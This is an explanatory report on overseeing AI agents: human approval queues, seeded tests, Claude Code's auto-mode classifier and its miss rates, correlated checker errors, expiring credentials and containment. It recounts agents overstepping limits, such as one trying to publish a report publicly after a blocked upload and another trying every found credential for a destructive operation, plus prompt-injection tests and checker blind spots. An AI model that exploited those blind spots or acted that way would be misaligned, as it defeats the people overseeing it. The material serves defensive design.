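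These results depend on a decline that Turan assumed rather than observed in people. Yan's experiment gives reason not to expect too much from shorter queues. One group set rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each category of action. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, yet they blocked only about 40% of the out-of-scope actions, 20 percentage points fewer than people who were prompted for every action. Most of their rules required a prompt, and when prompted they approved most of the out-of-scope actions. Eleven prompts is a light load, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

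### What to measure

Reid and colleagues list several measures of whether reviewers are coping. Four are especially useful at a gate, and each can mislead if an operator looks at it alone:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Requests are arriving faster than people can answer them | It looks excellent if the reviewer approves everything at once |
| Time spent per request | Decisions are too quick for anyone to have read the request | It includes time spent away from the screen |
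| Refusal rate | The agent or the reviewer has changed | It counts random refusals and sound ones alike |
| Seeded-test results | The reviewer is missing known bad requests | It covers only the types of error in the tests |

Besides arrival and decision times, the software should record when the reviewer opens each request. Otherwise, a long wait can look like careful reading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, comments became fewer while the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions spent longer in the queue.

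Time spent on the request itself is more informative. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Forcing reviewers to wait before they can click "approve" is unlikely to reproduce this difference. Becker and colleagues note that an enforced delay did not eliminate the problem with rare targets in an earlier experiment.

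A long run of approvals is, by itself, weak evidence that a reviewer is missing errors. If 1% of changes are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. It is still reasonable for a colleague to recheck a sample of the decisions after such a run.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a known bad request that the operator places among real ones, and approving it has no real effect. It measures the catch rate directly because the operator knows the right answer. Airports in many countries similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who detect an image learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low have to retrain.

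Tests may also improve detection by making bad items less rare. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. They then added 50 test trials that always contained a T and showed its position afterwards. With these tests, students found a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms did not increase. In another experiment, the benefit depended on how closely the tests matched the real targets. For the network company, this suggests that tests with wrong port numbers may do little to help a reviewer spot a harmful firewall rule.

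Evidence from other work is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and false alarms also rose. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. An operator can rely on seeded tests to measure how well review works, but not necessarily to improve it.

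The tests should draw on the company's near misses and cover each type of action that the gate holds. Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not when. The gate has to block the test action even if the reviewer approves it, and keep every trace of it out of the files and messages that other agents read. Otherwise, a billing agent might credit customers for an outage that never happened.

One test an hour would be the only extra request the reviewer has room for. It would lengthen the average wait from 10 minutes to 12 and raise the share of bad requests from 1% to about 5%.

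The results need careful reading, because small numbers of tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer refuses 4 of 30 bad requests, or 13%. The 95% range for the true catch rate runs from 4% to 31%. At the lower end, four or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, four or fewer would. The same method gives these ranges for other results:

| Tests | Refused | Measured catch rate | 95% range |
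|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 12% |
| 30 | 4 | 13% | 4% to 31% |
| 30 | 27 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 300 | 40 | 13% | 10% to 18% |
| 1,053 | 143 | 14% | 12% to 16% |

Thirty tests can distinguish a reviewer who catches nearly everything from one who catches very little. They cannot show whether a reviewer who refused four of the 30 is above the 10.4% break-even rate, and even 300 tests at the same refusal rate would not be quite enough. At one test an hour, 30 tests take about four eight-hour shifts and 300 take about 38. Pooling results from several reviewers is faster, but it can hide one who approves everything. The ranges are valid only if each test is a separate draw from similar requests. If all 30 tests use wrong port numbers, the result may not apply to other kinds of error.

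## Using an automated checker for routine approvals

An automated checker answers much faster than an engineer with a queue and doesn't tire. It also lets some bad actions through, so an operator needs to know how many and what kind before giving it routine approvals. Anthropic has published an unusual amount about one such checker, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model decides on actions that would otherwise wait for the user.

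Claude Code's auto mode began as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on 12 November that interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* ties this wider default to version 2.1.283, which was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it. Sessions started by a script and programs built on Anthropic's developer kit still start in manual mode. A company can therefore be using an automated checker that nobody there chose, although its administrators can turn it off.

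### From fixed rules to manual approval

Each proposed action goes through the same steps in the same order until one of them settles it.

Auto mode first applies fixed rules, in which the user or an administrator can list actions to deny, allow or ask about. It then lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without a further check, because version control lets the user inspect the edits later. Files that control the agent are an exception. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule so broad that nearly every command would skip the checker, such as one that permits all Python scripts.

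Rules like these are predictable but don't cover much. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the plain-language security rules that developers write for Claude Code and estimated what share its built-in controls could enforce. An automated count gave 16.6%, and labels from human annotators suggested the true share is lower. A typical rule the controls can't enforce is "Never commit secrets", because a permission rule can match a command or a file path but can't inspect a file's contents.

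Actions the rules don't decide go to the classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

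When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives notice of the block and an instruction to find a safer route without working around it. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If there is no user to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with other work.

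Such a limit is useful because some agents keep trying after they are blocked. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and a fixed gate blocked one of them seven times as it tried every credential it had found to carry out a destructive operation. A person should hear about this well before the seventh attempt. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so the person receiving the prompts will mostly see false alarms and could get used to approving them.

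Auto mode also checks handoffs between agents. When Claude delegates work to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction as if it came from the user, so the task looks fully authorised to it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, each action it takes, and its whole history when it finishes. The last check can only attach a warning to the results. In the company network, a similar check could compare what the configuration agent tells the billing agent with what an engineer approved.

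### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file searches. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed. It withholds tool results because they can carry a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has written to redirect the agent and placed somewhere such as a web page. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, but the classifier was then worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. With only tool calls, it missed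 the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

For the network company this is a serious gap. "Disable port 14" is a normal command, and only the alarm log shows that the fault is on port 15. A checker built exactly like auto mode would probably let the change through. *Shall We Approve?* does the opposite, giving its approving model shortened tool results and a report of the command's effects. It tells the model to treat these as evidence and not to follow any instructions in them. That could catch the wrong port, but it relies on the model obeying the warning. As a middle course, the gate's own software could fetch a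 few chosen facts, such as the alarm count for each port. Claude Code already does something like this. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and tells the classifier.

The wording of the checker's rules also makes a large difference. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on 2,643 invented tool calls with 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, which an operator could write in an afternoon, raised the catch rate of all 23 models compared, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. With the examples, its median response time was 120 milliseconds, and it cost 46 cents per thousand requests. Beno works for a company that sells approval software, and the data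 are synthetic, but most of the improvement also appeared in 16 scenarios written afterwards.

### How well auto mode performs

In the test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, unlike the testers' rate. If many testers saw the same few commands, the 89% is based on fewer distinct cases than it appears to be.

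Less obvious cases are harder. In March, Anthropic tried an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17%, and with so few cases the true figure could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but took something the user said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history.

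*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. An operator's own tests should also include ambiguous requests, such as "sort out the east router".

The March figures also show what the second stage does. The table adds what the mistakes would cost the network company, where a wrong change costs $50,000 and a needless refusal $300:

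| Setting | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed | Cost of mistakes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | $58 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | $86 |

The first setting blocks one good action in twelve, which a programmer would hardly tolerate. For the network company, though, it is the cheaper of the two settings as long as a wrong change costs more than about $23,000. The rates come from a coding agent and would differ for routers, but an operator buying a checker should ask whether the setting can be changed.

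Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It counted those with a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. This evidence is observational, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

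The speed figures have a similar weakness. People on Anthropic's business plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but people who were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt it.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary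 work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate attacks. If each scenario counts only once, zero successes in 72 is still consistent with a success rate of about 4% on similar attacks.

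The zero is also weaker evidence for the checker than it appears. With all safeguards switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, that is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are better evidence that an automated checker helps. In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its own automatic review was on. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

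An outside researcher, Rehberger, soon found an attack that the commissioned test hadn't included. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that he published it on 26 August 2026 and that it worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warns that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. They do show that zero successes on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of safety against other attacks. Willison, who had asked for independent confirmation, prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

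### What the person added

The 1,053 cases can also show whether a person adds anything to the checker. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
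| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an action needed approval from both the checker and the person, the gate would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The person would have caught 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or about 5%.

If people and the checker made their mistakes independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that got past the checker were probably harder for people to spot too.

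In the network example, a checker with an 89% catch rate leaves $55 of expected harm per change. Adding a hurried human reviewer who catches 5% of the remaining harm saves less than $3 and costs $52 in waiting and reviewer time. On these figures, a company that already has such a checker shouldn't also ask a hurried person to click through every change.

The result doesn't show what an attentive specialist would add, because most of the testers can't have been weighing each request. An engineer who knew the equipment and had the evidence might have caught some of the 110 commands that both the testers and the checker missed, but nobody knows how many. An engineer may also know things that no checker is given, such as that the customer on port 14 is moving its servers tonight.

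If a specialist caught half of the checker's misses, the combined catch rate would be about 94%, and the specialist would save $27.50 per change. That is less than the $52 the review costs, but the review would be worth paying for wherever a wrong change costs more than about $95,000. The threshold falls if only a few changes go to the specialist, because the queue is shorter. This fits the Five Eyes advice to keep a person on high-stakes actions. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

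### Why several checkers can fail together

A second checker may cost less than the specialist, but it tends to miss the same bad actions as the first because AI models learn from similar data by similar methods. Two checkers that each miss 11% of bad actions would both miss only about 1.2% if their mistakes were unrelated, and overlapping mistakes raise that figure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even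 when they came from different companies, so the two best checkers on the market may not be very independent of each other.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar, newer evidence. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote usually did not select it when most of the others were wrong.

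This is a reason to let any one checker's refusal stop an action at an approval gate, though doing so causes more false alarms. If 15 checkers each wrongly blocked a different 0.4% of good actions, together they would block about 6%.

The 60% comes from exam questions and can't be used directly in a calculation about a gate. A checker only allows or blocks, so two checkers that are both wrong about a bad action always give the same answer. The operator needs to know what share of the first checker's misses the second one catches. If the second catches half, two checkers that each miss 11% of bad actions together let through 5.5%. If it catches 5%, as with the inattentive testers, they let through 10.4%, and the second checker is close to useless. The operator can measure this share by running both checkers on the same seeded tests and filling in the four-way table above.

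The agent and its checker can share mistakes too. In auto mode, one Claude model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers scored less accurate models than itself too highly, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models as code reviewers, warns that models can favour outputs like their own. Withholding the agent's explanations probably reduces the problem, but none of the tests of auto mode described above tried a checker from another company on the same agent.

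Giving the checker different information from the agent is likely to help more than using a different company's model. A simple rule that holds any command to disable a port with no recent alarms would catch the wrong-port error however persuasive the diagnosis was, and it shares no training data with the agent.

### When to move an action from a person to a checker

Reid and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the degree to which it can decide on and carry out actions independently, and note that approval checkpoints can govern it. An operator can therefore raise autonomy gradually, one type of action at a time:

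| Stage | Who decides | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person decides, and the software records what the checker would have done | How many harmful actions the checker would have allowed |
| 2 | The checker decides, and a person inspects a sample afterwards | Whether the first results hold up in live use |
| 3 | The checker decides, and the sample shrinks | Whether anything has changed |

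How long a clean record has to be before the person steps back depends on how rare harm must be. Suppose the true share of harmful actions is p. The chance of seeing none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the highest plausible rate after n actions without harm, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such actions, the rate could still be about 1%. In the company network, the agent's error rate is already about 1% without a checker, so 300 clean changes would be almost no evidence that the checker helps.

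The break-even rule says how low the rate has to be. Suppose the person catches half of the wrong changes, which is much better than the paid testers did but a reasonable hope for a well-designed review. Reviewing a change costs $52, and it pays only if

p × 50% × $50,000 > $52

so only if p is above 0.208%. To be confident that the rate is lower than this, the operator needs 3 / 0.00208, or about 1,440, clean actions. At 24 changes an hour, they take 60 hours to collect. A better reviewer sets a higher bar for the checker:

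| Person's catch rate | Review stops paying below | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.76% | 390 |
| 50% | 0.21% | 1,440 |
| 90% | 0.12% | 2,600 |

An action should count as "clean" only if somebody confirmed afterwards that it was right, for example by comparing it with the repair log. An absence of complaints isn't enough. The count should include only actions of the type in question that the checker would have allowed.

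Requiring a trial with no harmful changes can reject a checker that is good enough. A checker that catches 89% of wrong changes leaves about 0.11% of all changes wrong, which is well below the limit, but it has only about a one in five chance of getting through 1,440 changes without a harmful one. A longer trial that allows some misses is fairer. Up to 13 harmful changes in 10,000 would still show that the rate is below 0.208%, and this checker would pass about 78% of the time. The trial would take 17 days of uninterrupted traffic, and a person would still decide on every change so that the checker's misses might be caught.

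Seeded tests are quicker. About 100 of those 10,000 changes would be wrong, so 100 seeded bad requests would measure what the checker misses just as well, and software can run them in minutes. The checker would pass if it missed no more than 13. The tests work only if they resemble the errors the agent really makes, so the live trial is still worth running. A model can also give different answers to the same request, so each test needs repeating. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 20 repeats showed only that one model's verdicts changed less than about 16% of the time.

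A person should keep approving some types of action, however good the record looks. If a wrong change costs $5 million instead of $50,000, the same calculation requires about 144,000 clean actions, or 250 days of traffic. Actions that do harm only in combination are also poor candidates for automated approval. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI models' judgements with human annotators' on 200 records of coding agents at work. The models agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to follow all of an agent's actions through a long log and judge the combined result.

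A checker's record also goes out of date. Since March, Anthropic has moved auto mode's classifier to a newer model and changed many of its rules. For example, early versions blocked any direct push of code to a project's main branch, but current versions allow it by default. An operator who relies on a supplier's checker should rerun the seeded tests after every update and return the decisions to a person if the checker fails.

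## Tying each approval to a credential that expires

Engineers and automated checkers can refuse only the actions that reach the gate. A thief who copies the configuration agent's router password can log in from another computer and send commands that never enter the approval queue, so even the best reviewer catches none of them.

The router therefore has to check the approval itself. It should carry out a change only if the command arrives with a credential showing that an authorised person approved that exact change. The credential should also expire soon after the approval, so that a stolen copy is of little use.

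### How attackers use credentials that keep working

Attackers have begun to automate credential theft. The best-known case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass search for credentials. The campaign took less than six hours and captured thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The AI agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed technical problems and switched network addresses without human help.

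The traffic came from the victim's own cloud systems, so its addresses looked legitimate. A router that accepts any command from a familiar address would have accepted the commands in this traffic.

Google also found an exposed server running a system called Recon, which sorted more than 23,800 stolen secrets and checked them in real time. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds that thieves now search the configuration files of AI development tools, and that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during the year. Some sellers pass their customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials. If every credential expired within an hour, these sellers would have to refill the pool constantly.

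Google sells security services, and its findings come largely from attacks its own teams investigated or tracked. These findings show what attackers can do, but not how likely any one company is to lose a key.

Biometric Update also describes a case, reported by METR, in which an attacker found an exposed agent dashboard, prompted the agent to reveal the key it used to pay for an AI model, and used that key for about three weeks. METR valued the stolen usage at about $600,000, or roughly $1,200 an hour. A key that expired after an hour would have limited each theft to about $1,200, but the attacker could have asked the agent for the next key. Continuing for three weeks would have taken about 500 visits to the dashboard, and someone might have noticed any one of them. A better defence is to keep the key where the model can't read it, for example in separate software that adds the key to outgoing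 requests.

### From proposal to expiry

Suppose the configuration agent in the company network has correctly identified port 15 as faulty. It proposes the exact command, "disable port 15 on the east router", and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that other systems can check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own keys and listing them in a registry, so that other systems can refuse any key that isn't listed.

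An engineer then approves the command on a separate channel that the agent cannot read or write to, such as a phone app. The engineer logs in with a physical security key, and the app signs a fingerprint of the command, a short code that changes if any character of the command changes. The app must compute the fingerprint from the text on the screen, because otherwise tampered software could display port 15 and obtain a signature for port 14. A signed approval also prevents the mistake of the OpenAI agent that took another agent's "GO" as permission to continue attacking Hugging Face.

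Next, an issuing service checks the engineer's signature and creates a credential that names the agent, the router and the fingerprint, works once, and expires after two minutes. Biometric Update reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that static keys and long-lived bearer tokens don't prove who is presenting them. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. The issuing service can instead tie the credential to the agent's private key, so that the agent must sign each use and a copied credential is useless on its own.

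The router compares the fingerprint with the command it received. It also checks the signatures, the target, the time and whether anyone has already used the credential. Many routers can't do all this, but a gateway in front of them can, provided the routers accept commands only from the gateway. The gateway then holds the administrator password and needs the strongest protection in the network.

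Finally, the credential expires after one use or two minutes, whichever comes first. The table shows what an attacker could still do at each step:

| Step | With a stolen agent key | With a stolen approver account | By changing the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Submit bad requests or flood the queue | Nothing, unless the account can also submit requests | Put a different command in front of the reviewer |
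| Approval | Nothing | Approve any waiting request within the account's limits | Succeed only if the app displays one command and signs another |
| Issue | Collect credentials for approved actions | Cause the service to issue credentials for bad requests | Nothing, because the fingerprint no longer matches |
| Check at the router | Run an approved action, perhaps at a bad moment | Get bad actions accepted as genuine | Nothing, for the same reason |
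| Expiry | Submit new requests until the registry drops the key | Approve new requests until someone suspends the account | Nothing, because the old approval no longer works |

The approver's account is the weakest point, and a thief who has both it and the agent's key can propose changes and approve them. The company should keep the account and the key on separate machines and require a second approver for the most dangerous changes. Since a reviewer in this example can handle 30 requests an hour, the issuing service could also suspend an account that approves more.

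None of these checks ensures that the engineer's decision is right. If the engineer approves disabling port 14 by mistake, the system will still disable it.

A narrow credential also depends on the software that enforces its limits. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models, to turn restricted keys into full administrator access. It also describes a campaign, probably run with the help of a language model, that was targeting hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut servers became known. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline. Help Net Security reports that by November Google had found one that compared web applications before and after a patch, found the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. The company should be ready to patch its gateway within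 hours.

### When an agent acts for someone without permission

A router that checks only the agent's permissions will accept a command no matter who requested it, so the agent can become a confused deputy. For example, a support clerk without access to the routers could write "port 15 is unsafe, shut it down" in a fault ticket. The diagnostic agent copies this into its report, and the configuration agent, which has access, prepares the command.

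The usual remedy is to name the original requester in the credential. The issuing service then grants an action only if both the requester and the agent are allowed to take it. The clerk's request would fail because the clerk can't disable ports. The same rule would stop the insider in the Five Eyes update scenario, who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs, from using the agent's permission to do so.

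This works only if every agent passes on the requester's identity. If the diagnostic agent passes on only plain text, the configuration agent can't tell that the request began with a clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording the chain of grants whenever one agent delegates to another. A request with a missing link should get at most the lowest level of access. If the chain begins inside another company, the operator probably can't verify every link, so it has to treat that company as the requester and limit what that company can ask for.

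A person may also have permission for an action they never requested. Suppose an engineer with full access tells the agent to clear some alarms, but a log contains an attacker's instruction to disable port 15. The engineer and the agent are both allowed to disable ports, so the rule permits the command. The engineer would have to spot it at the approval step.

### Approvals that are out of date

In the Five Eyes customer-support scenario, permissions stored at start-up let an attacker misuse account functions through a compromised scheduling component, and from there the attacker reached the billing and refund agents. The guidance attributes this to a stale "allow" decision and recommends checking identity and permission on every request. Those checks help if something has changed since start-up, such as the company removing the component from its registry, but a permission that is too broad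 will still pass them. A credential that allows the agent only to read the account of the customer who opened the ticket would block the account changes, though the attacker could still read the accounts in open tickets. To stop the attacker from going further, the company should keep the billing agent on a separate part of the network and have it require a separate credential for each refund.

An engineer's approval can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer approves a change at 4 p.m. that is scheduled for 2 a.m., when fewer customers are online, and a technician repairs port 15 at midnight. The approval is genuine, but the repair has removed the reason for it. The approval should record the facts behind it, such as the alarms on port 15, and the gateway should check them again just before the change. If they no longer hold, the request goes back to a person.

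The service should issue the credential at 2 a.m. rather than at 4 p.m., because a credential issued in the afternoon could be stolen that evening. The approval can safely wait in a database for those ten hours because nobody can use it to log in.

### Revoking access from running agents

A credential may expire too late to stop an attack. If a thief steals a one-hour key at a random moment, the key has an 11 in 12 chance of working for at least another five minutes, long enough for the theft that Microsoft described. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that criminals will favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". The operator therefore needs a way to revoke a credential before it expires.

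Cancelling an agent's credential at the issuing service only prevents the agent from getting another one. The agent may already have an open connection to a router that checked its identity only at login. It may also have commands waiting in a queue, or sub-agents with credentials of their own. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent starts. If the configuration agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, revoking the first agent's credential could leave the other 12 running.

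Each sub-agent's credential should therefore name the credential it came from, grant no additional permissions and expire no later. The gateway can then reject every credential that descends from a revoked one. The operator's stop command must also close open connections, clear the queue and halt the agents' programs. Regularly comparing the registry with the running agents, as the guidance recommends, would help find any sub-agent that never registered.

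Revocation works fastest if the gateway checks for it before every command. If the gateway instead downloads a list of revoked credentials every ten minutes, a thief can keep using a revoked credential for five minutes on average. The configuration agent makes only two changes in that time, but an attacker's software can work much faster. Help Net Security reports that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked them. Even at two million calls a day, it would make about 7,000 in five minutes. In other cases, thieves ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. Limiting the number of uses is therefore important even for a credential that expires quickly.

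Stopping an agent halfway can cause harm too. If a router change needs 12 commands and revocation takes effect after the sixth, the router could be left in a state nobody intended. The gateway should finish or reverse a change that an engineer has approved, unless that approval is in doubt.

Shared keys make revocation harder. If all five agents in the network use one key, the operator can't lock out a thief without also stopping billing and customer notices, so they may hesitate. With separate keys, the operator can cut off one agent immediately.

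### What short-lived credentials cost

A common worry is that issuing a credential for every action will slow the agents down. Suppose that issuing and checking one takes half a second, an invented figure that an operator should replace with a measured one. For the configuration agent, which proposes 24 changes an hour around the clock, three kinds of credential compare as follows:

| | 90-day key | One-hour key | Two-minute credential for each action |
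|---|---|---|---|
| Number issued in 90 days | 1 | 2,160 | 51,840 |
| Average time left if stolen unused | 45 days | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| What a thief can do with it | Anything the agent can do | Anything the agent can do | One approved change |
| Cost of added delay in 90 days | None | Almost none, if software renews it in advance | $2,160 |

At $5 a minute, a half-second delay costs about four cents. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself cost $52 per change, so a company that already reviews its changes would hardly notice the extra delay.

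An outage of the issuing service would cost much more. Downtime of 0.1% would be about 2.2 hours in 90 days, and a single outage of that length would delay 52 changes by an average of 65 minutes each, at a cost of nearly $17,000. One-hour keys would let the agents keep working through a short outage, and an outage would probably not affect a 90-day key. A second issuing service would reduce the risk. The company could also keep an emergency credential that two engineers have to unlock together, though this is a standing key and needs the same protection as any other.

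Together, the delay and the outage cost about $19,000 every 90 days. Compared with a 90-day key, the arrangement pays for itself if it prevents one $50,000 loss about every eight months. A thief with 45 days of access could make many harmful changes, so preventing one theft might cover the cost for years. The $19,000 doesn't include building and maintaining the registry, the issuing service and the gateway, which could easily be the largest expense for a small company.

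The company can reserve single-action credentials for changes that need a person's approval. The Five Eyes guidance recommends just-in-time credentials, which a service issues only when an agent needs them, for high-impact or privileged actions. In the network example, actions that the scoring table allows automatically could share a one-hour key that works for nothing else. If six of the 24 changes an hour need a person's approval, the service issues about 13,000 single-action credentials in 90 days instead of 51,840. Someone who steals the one-hour key could still read logs and move traffic until it expires, so the gateway should also cap the traffic the key can move to the spare link.

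## Limiting and undoing actions that should not have been approved

A router will carry out a wrong command if an engineer has approved it. The damage then depends on how many systems the change affects, how soon somebody notices, and whether anyone can restore the earlier state. Six controls limit that damage, most of them with less waiting than an approval gate:

| Control | What triggers it | How fast it works | What it cannot reverse |
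|---|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Nothing, since it is always in force | Immediately | Damage inside the boundary |
| Rate limit | The agent reaches a set number of actions | Immediately | Actions within the limit |
| Release to a few systems first | Signs of trouble in the first group | Within the time set for watching | Errors that appear later |
| Cancellation period | A person or a program cancels the action | Immediately, if the period is still running | Anything once the period ends |
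| Checkpoint with rollback | Somebody finds an error | Seconds to hours after that | Effects outside the saved systems |
| Authority to stop an agent | An alert or a person's judgement | Seconds to an hour after that | Anything the agent has already done |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend versions of most of these controls and advise putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They don't say how fast the controls work or how much harm each one prevents, so an operator has to find that out by testing.

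### Separation and rate limits

The joint guidance advises keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and preventing agents from writing to the logs. The network company could go further and divide its 500 devices into five zones of 100, each with its own configuration agent and credentials. A wrong command or stolen credential would then affect at most 100 devices, and changes would wait no longer than before.

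The zones help less if all five agents use the same model and instructions, because they could then make the same mistake in all five zones on the same morning.

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Suppose an attacker takes over the configuration agent and sends ten changes a minute, and the company needs 20 minutes to notice and stop it. Without a limit, 200 changes go through. If the gateway allows one change every two minutes, only ten do. A limit of 30 an hour allows the same average rate but is weaker, because the attacker can make all 30 changes in the first three minutes.

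Strict spacing also delays legitimate changes. If the agent's usual 24 changes an hour arrive at random, a two-minute gap delays each one by about four minutes on average, which costs $20 per change. A one-minute gap reduces that cost to less than $2 but lets 20 of the attacker's changes through instead of ten. The shorter gap is probably better for a company that expects few attacks.

An agent that can start sub-agents can use them to get around a per-agent limit. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest platform-wide limits on the number of sub-agents running at once, their call rate and their resource use. Rate limits don't help when a single action does all the damage, as a change to the shared firewall rule could.

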